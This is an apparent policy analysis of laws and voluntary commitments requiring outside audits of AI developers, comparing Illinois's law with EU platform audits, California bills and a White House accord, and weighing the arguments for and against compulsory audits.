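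The code doesn't stop developers from choosing or paying their evaluators. It does more to protect outside researchers after a model's release. Developers that sign must generally give some independent evaluators free access, and they promise not to retaliate against good-faith testing. Researchers have been asking American companies for a similar safe harbour.

### What platform audits show

The law firm Cooley (2026) compares Illinois's audits to those under the EU's Digital Services Act. Under Article 37 of that act, social networks, online shops and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must each pay for an annual audit of how they handle matters such as illegal content, advertising and risks to users.

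Article 37 has more detailed rules on conflicts than the Illinois law. An auditor can't have sold the platform other services related to the subject of the audit in the previous 12 months, and must promise not to do so for 12 months afterwards. It can't audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. Its fee can't depend on the result.

These rules wouldn't remove every conflict in AI auditing. Accenture could argue that promoting Anthropic's tools is unrelated to the safety practices it evaluates, so the ban on related services might not apply. Ten years is also a long time for an auditor to depend on one client, although the Sarbanes-Oxley Act limits only how long the partner in charge can serve, not how long the firm can.

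The auditor gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and must explain anything it couldn't audit. A platform that receives any opinion other than "positive" has a month to say how it will respond to the auditor's recommendations. This requirement would be a useful addition to Illinois's law, under which auditors must make recommendations but developers don't have to respond to them.

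Platforms published the first round of audits in late 2024. Large accounting and consulting firms did most of these audits, and they found that many platforms had failed to meet some of their duties. This is good evidence that auditors will sometimes criticise a company that chose and paid them, especially when the law requires them to check each duty separately.

The audits were less helpful on the hardest questions. Some auditors declined to reach conclusions about duties the European Commission was already investigating, often the most disputed ones. Some of the law's duties are also vague, such as reducing risks to elections or mental health, and auditors often relied on measures of compliance the platforms had defined. Illinois's auditors will have a similar problem when they check developers against frameworks the developers wrote.

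### The White House Accord

The accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026 is much weaker than any of these laws. CNBC describes it as a voluntary, one-page document that encourages companies to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. President Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". A company that chose an auditor in which it owned shares might be criticised but would face no penalty under the accord.

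An AI company could claim to honour the accord by commissioning either a month-long investigation with access to training data or a short review by one of its business partners. The accord may still encourage a reluctant company to admit evaluators for the first time, because executives made the promise in public. CNBC reported in October that questions about evaluators' funding, access and reporting remained unanswered.

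### The case for compulsory audits

The main argument for a legal duty to undergo audits is that developers could no longer decide whether an audit happens. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, told Jefferson Public Radio that strong legal requirements can prevent companies from testing models merely to reassure the public. The station also cites a Carnegie Endowment survey in which about three in four Californians said the government should require tests of advanced models.

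Anthropic has moved towards this view. In 2024, it argued that developers and governments should first experiment with outside testing to find out what worked. *SB 813* (2026), a bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quotes a June 2026 essay in which Dario Amodei called for binding rules. He wanted qualified third parties to test powerful models for risks in hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government would be able to block the release of a model that failed to meet high safety standards.

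Anthropic's accompanying proposal would also give evaluators more freedom to publish than Illinois does. Each evaluator would publish its own review of the developer's risk report and say whether the redactions were appropriate. Anthropic has a commercial reason to want such a law, because it would impose the same costs and embarrassment on its competitors. That motive isn't a reason to reject the proposal. It may help explain why Anthropic asked for less openness in private negotiations a few months later, when its competitors had no such obligation.

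Requiring audits would still leave developers with considerable power over their auditors. Under Illinois's law, for instance, a developer can replace its auditor every year, so an auditor that writes a critical report could lose its next contract. To reduce that pressure, legislators would have to let someone else choose the auditor, or at least make auditors hard to dismiss.

### The case against

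Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warned in the same Jefferson Public Radio story that companies tend to do the minimum when they have an assessment only because the law requires it. Evaluators may then find it harder to persuade staff to make deeper changes. This is a more serious problem for an audit of paperwork than for a test of a model's abilities, because a company can produce a procedure without believing in it. The outcome is even worse under New York City's law on hiring software, because outsiders can't tell whether a company without an audit needed one.

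There may also be too few qualified auditors. In *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, Malackowski and Malackowski (2026) argued that the state had described "a profession that does not exist". The FRONTIER Act partly allows for this, because the largest developers wouldn't need an IVO until a year after the government had licensed one with room for another client. Illinois has no such exception. Developers covered by its law might turn to large accounting firms, which have plenty of staff and experience checking internal controls but much less experience testing whether an AI model is deceiving people.

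Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce, a business group, objected that weak audits could do more harm than no audits. According to Citizen Portal, she called an earlier draft of AB 1405 "premature" because auditors had no objective standards to follow. She said a register without such standards would lead to audits of doubtful quality and "breed distrust". The danger is real, even though many of the companies she represents would rather not have new rules, because customers may assume that a state-registered auditor is a good one. Both California laws require the agency to publish a statement that it isn't endorsing anyone, but few customers are likely to read it.

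Waiting for better standards might also keep the profession small, because auditors have little reason to train staff or develop methods while audits are optional. Illinois will begin its audits a year before California starts registering auditors, and other states could learn from the first Illinois reports which parts of the work are too vague to check.

Illinois could make those reports more useful with a few changes that don't depend on better science. It could give the attorney general the unredacted version, let auditors interview staff in private, and bar auditors for a year from taking a job at the developer. It could also let auditors publicly dispute redactions and misleading summaries of their work. Anthropic already lets METR publicly dispute redactions.
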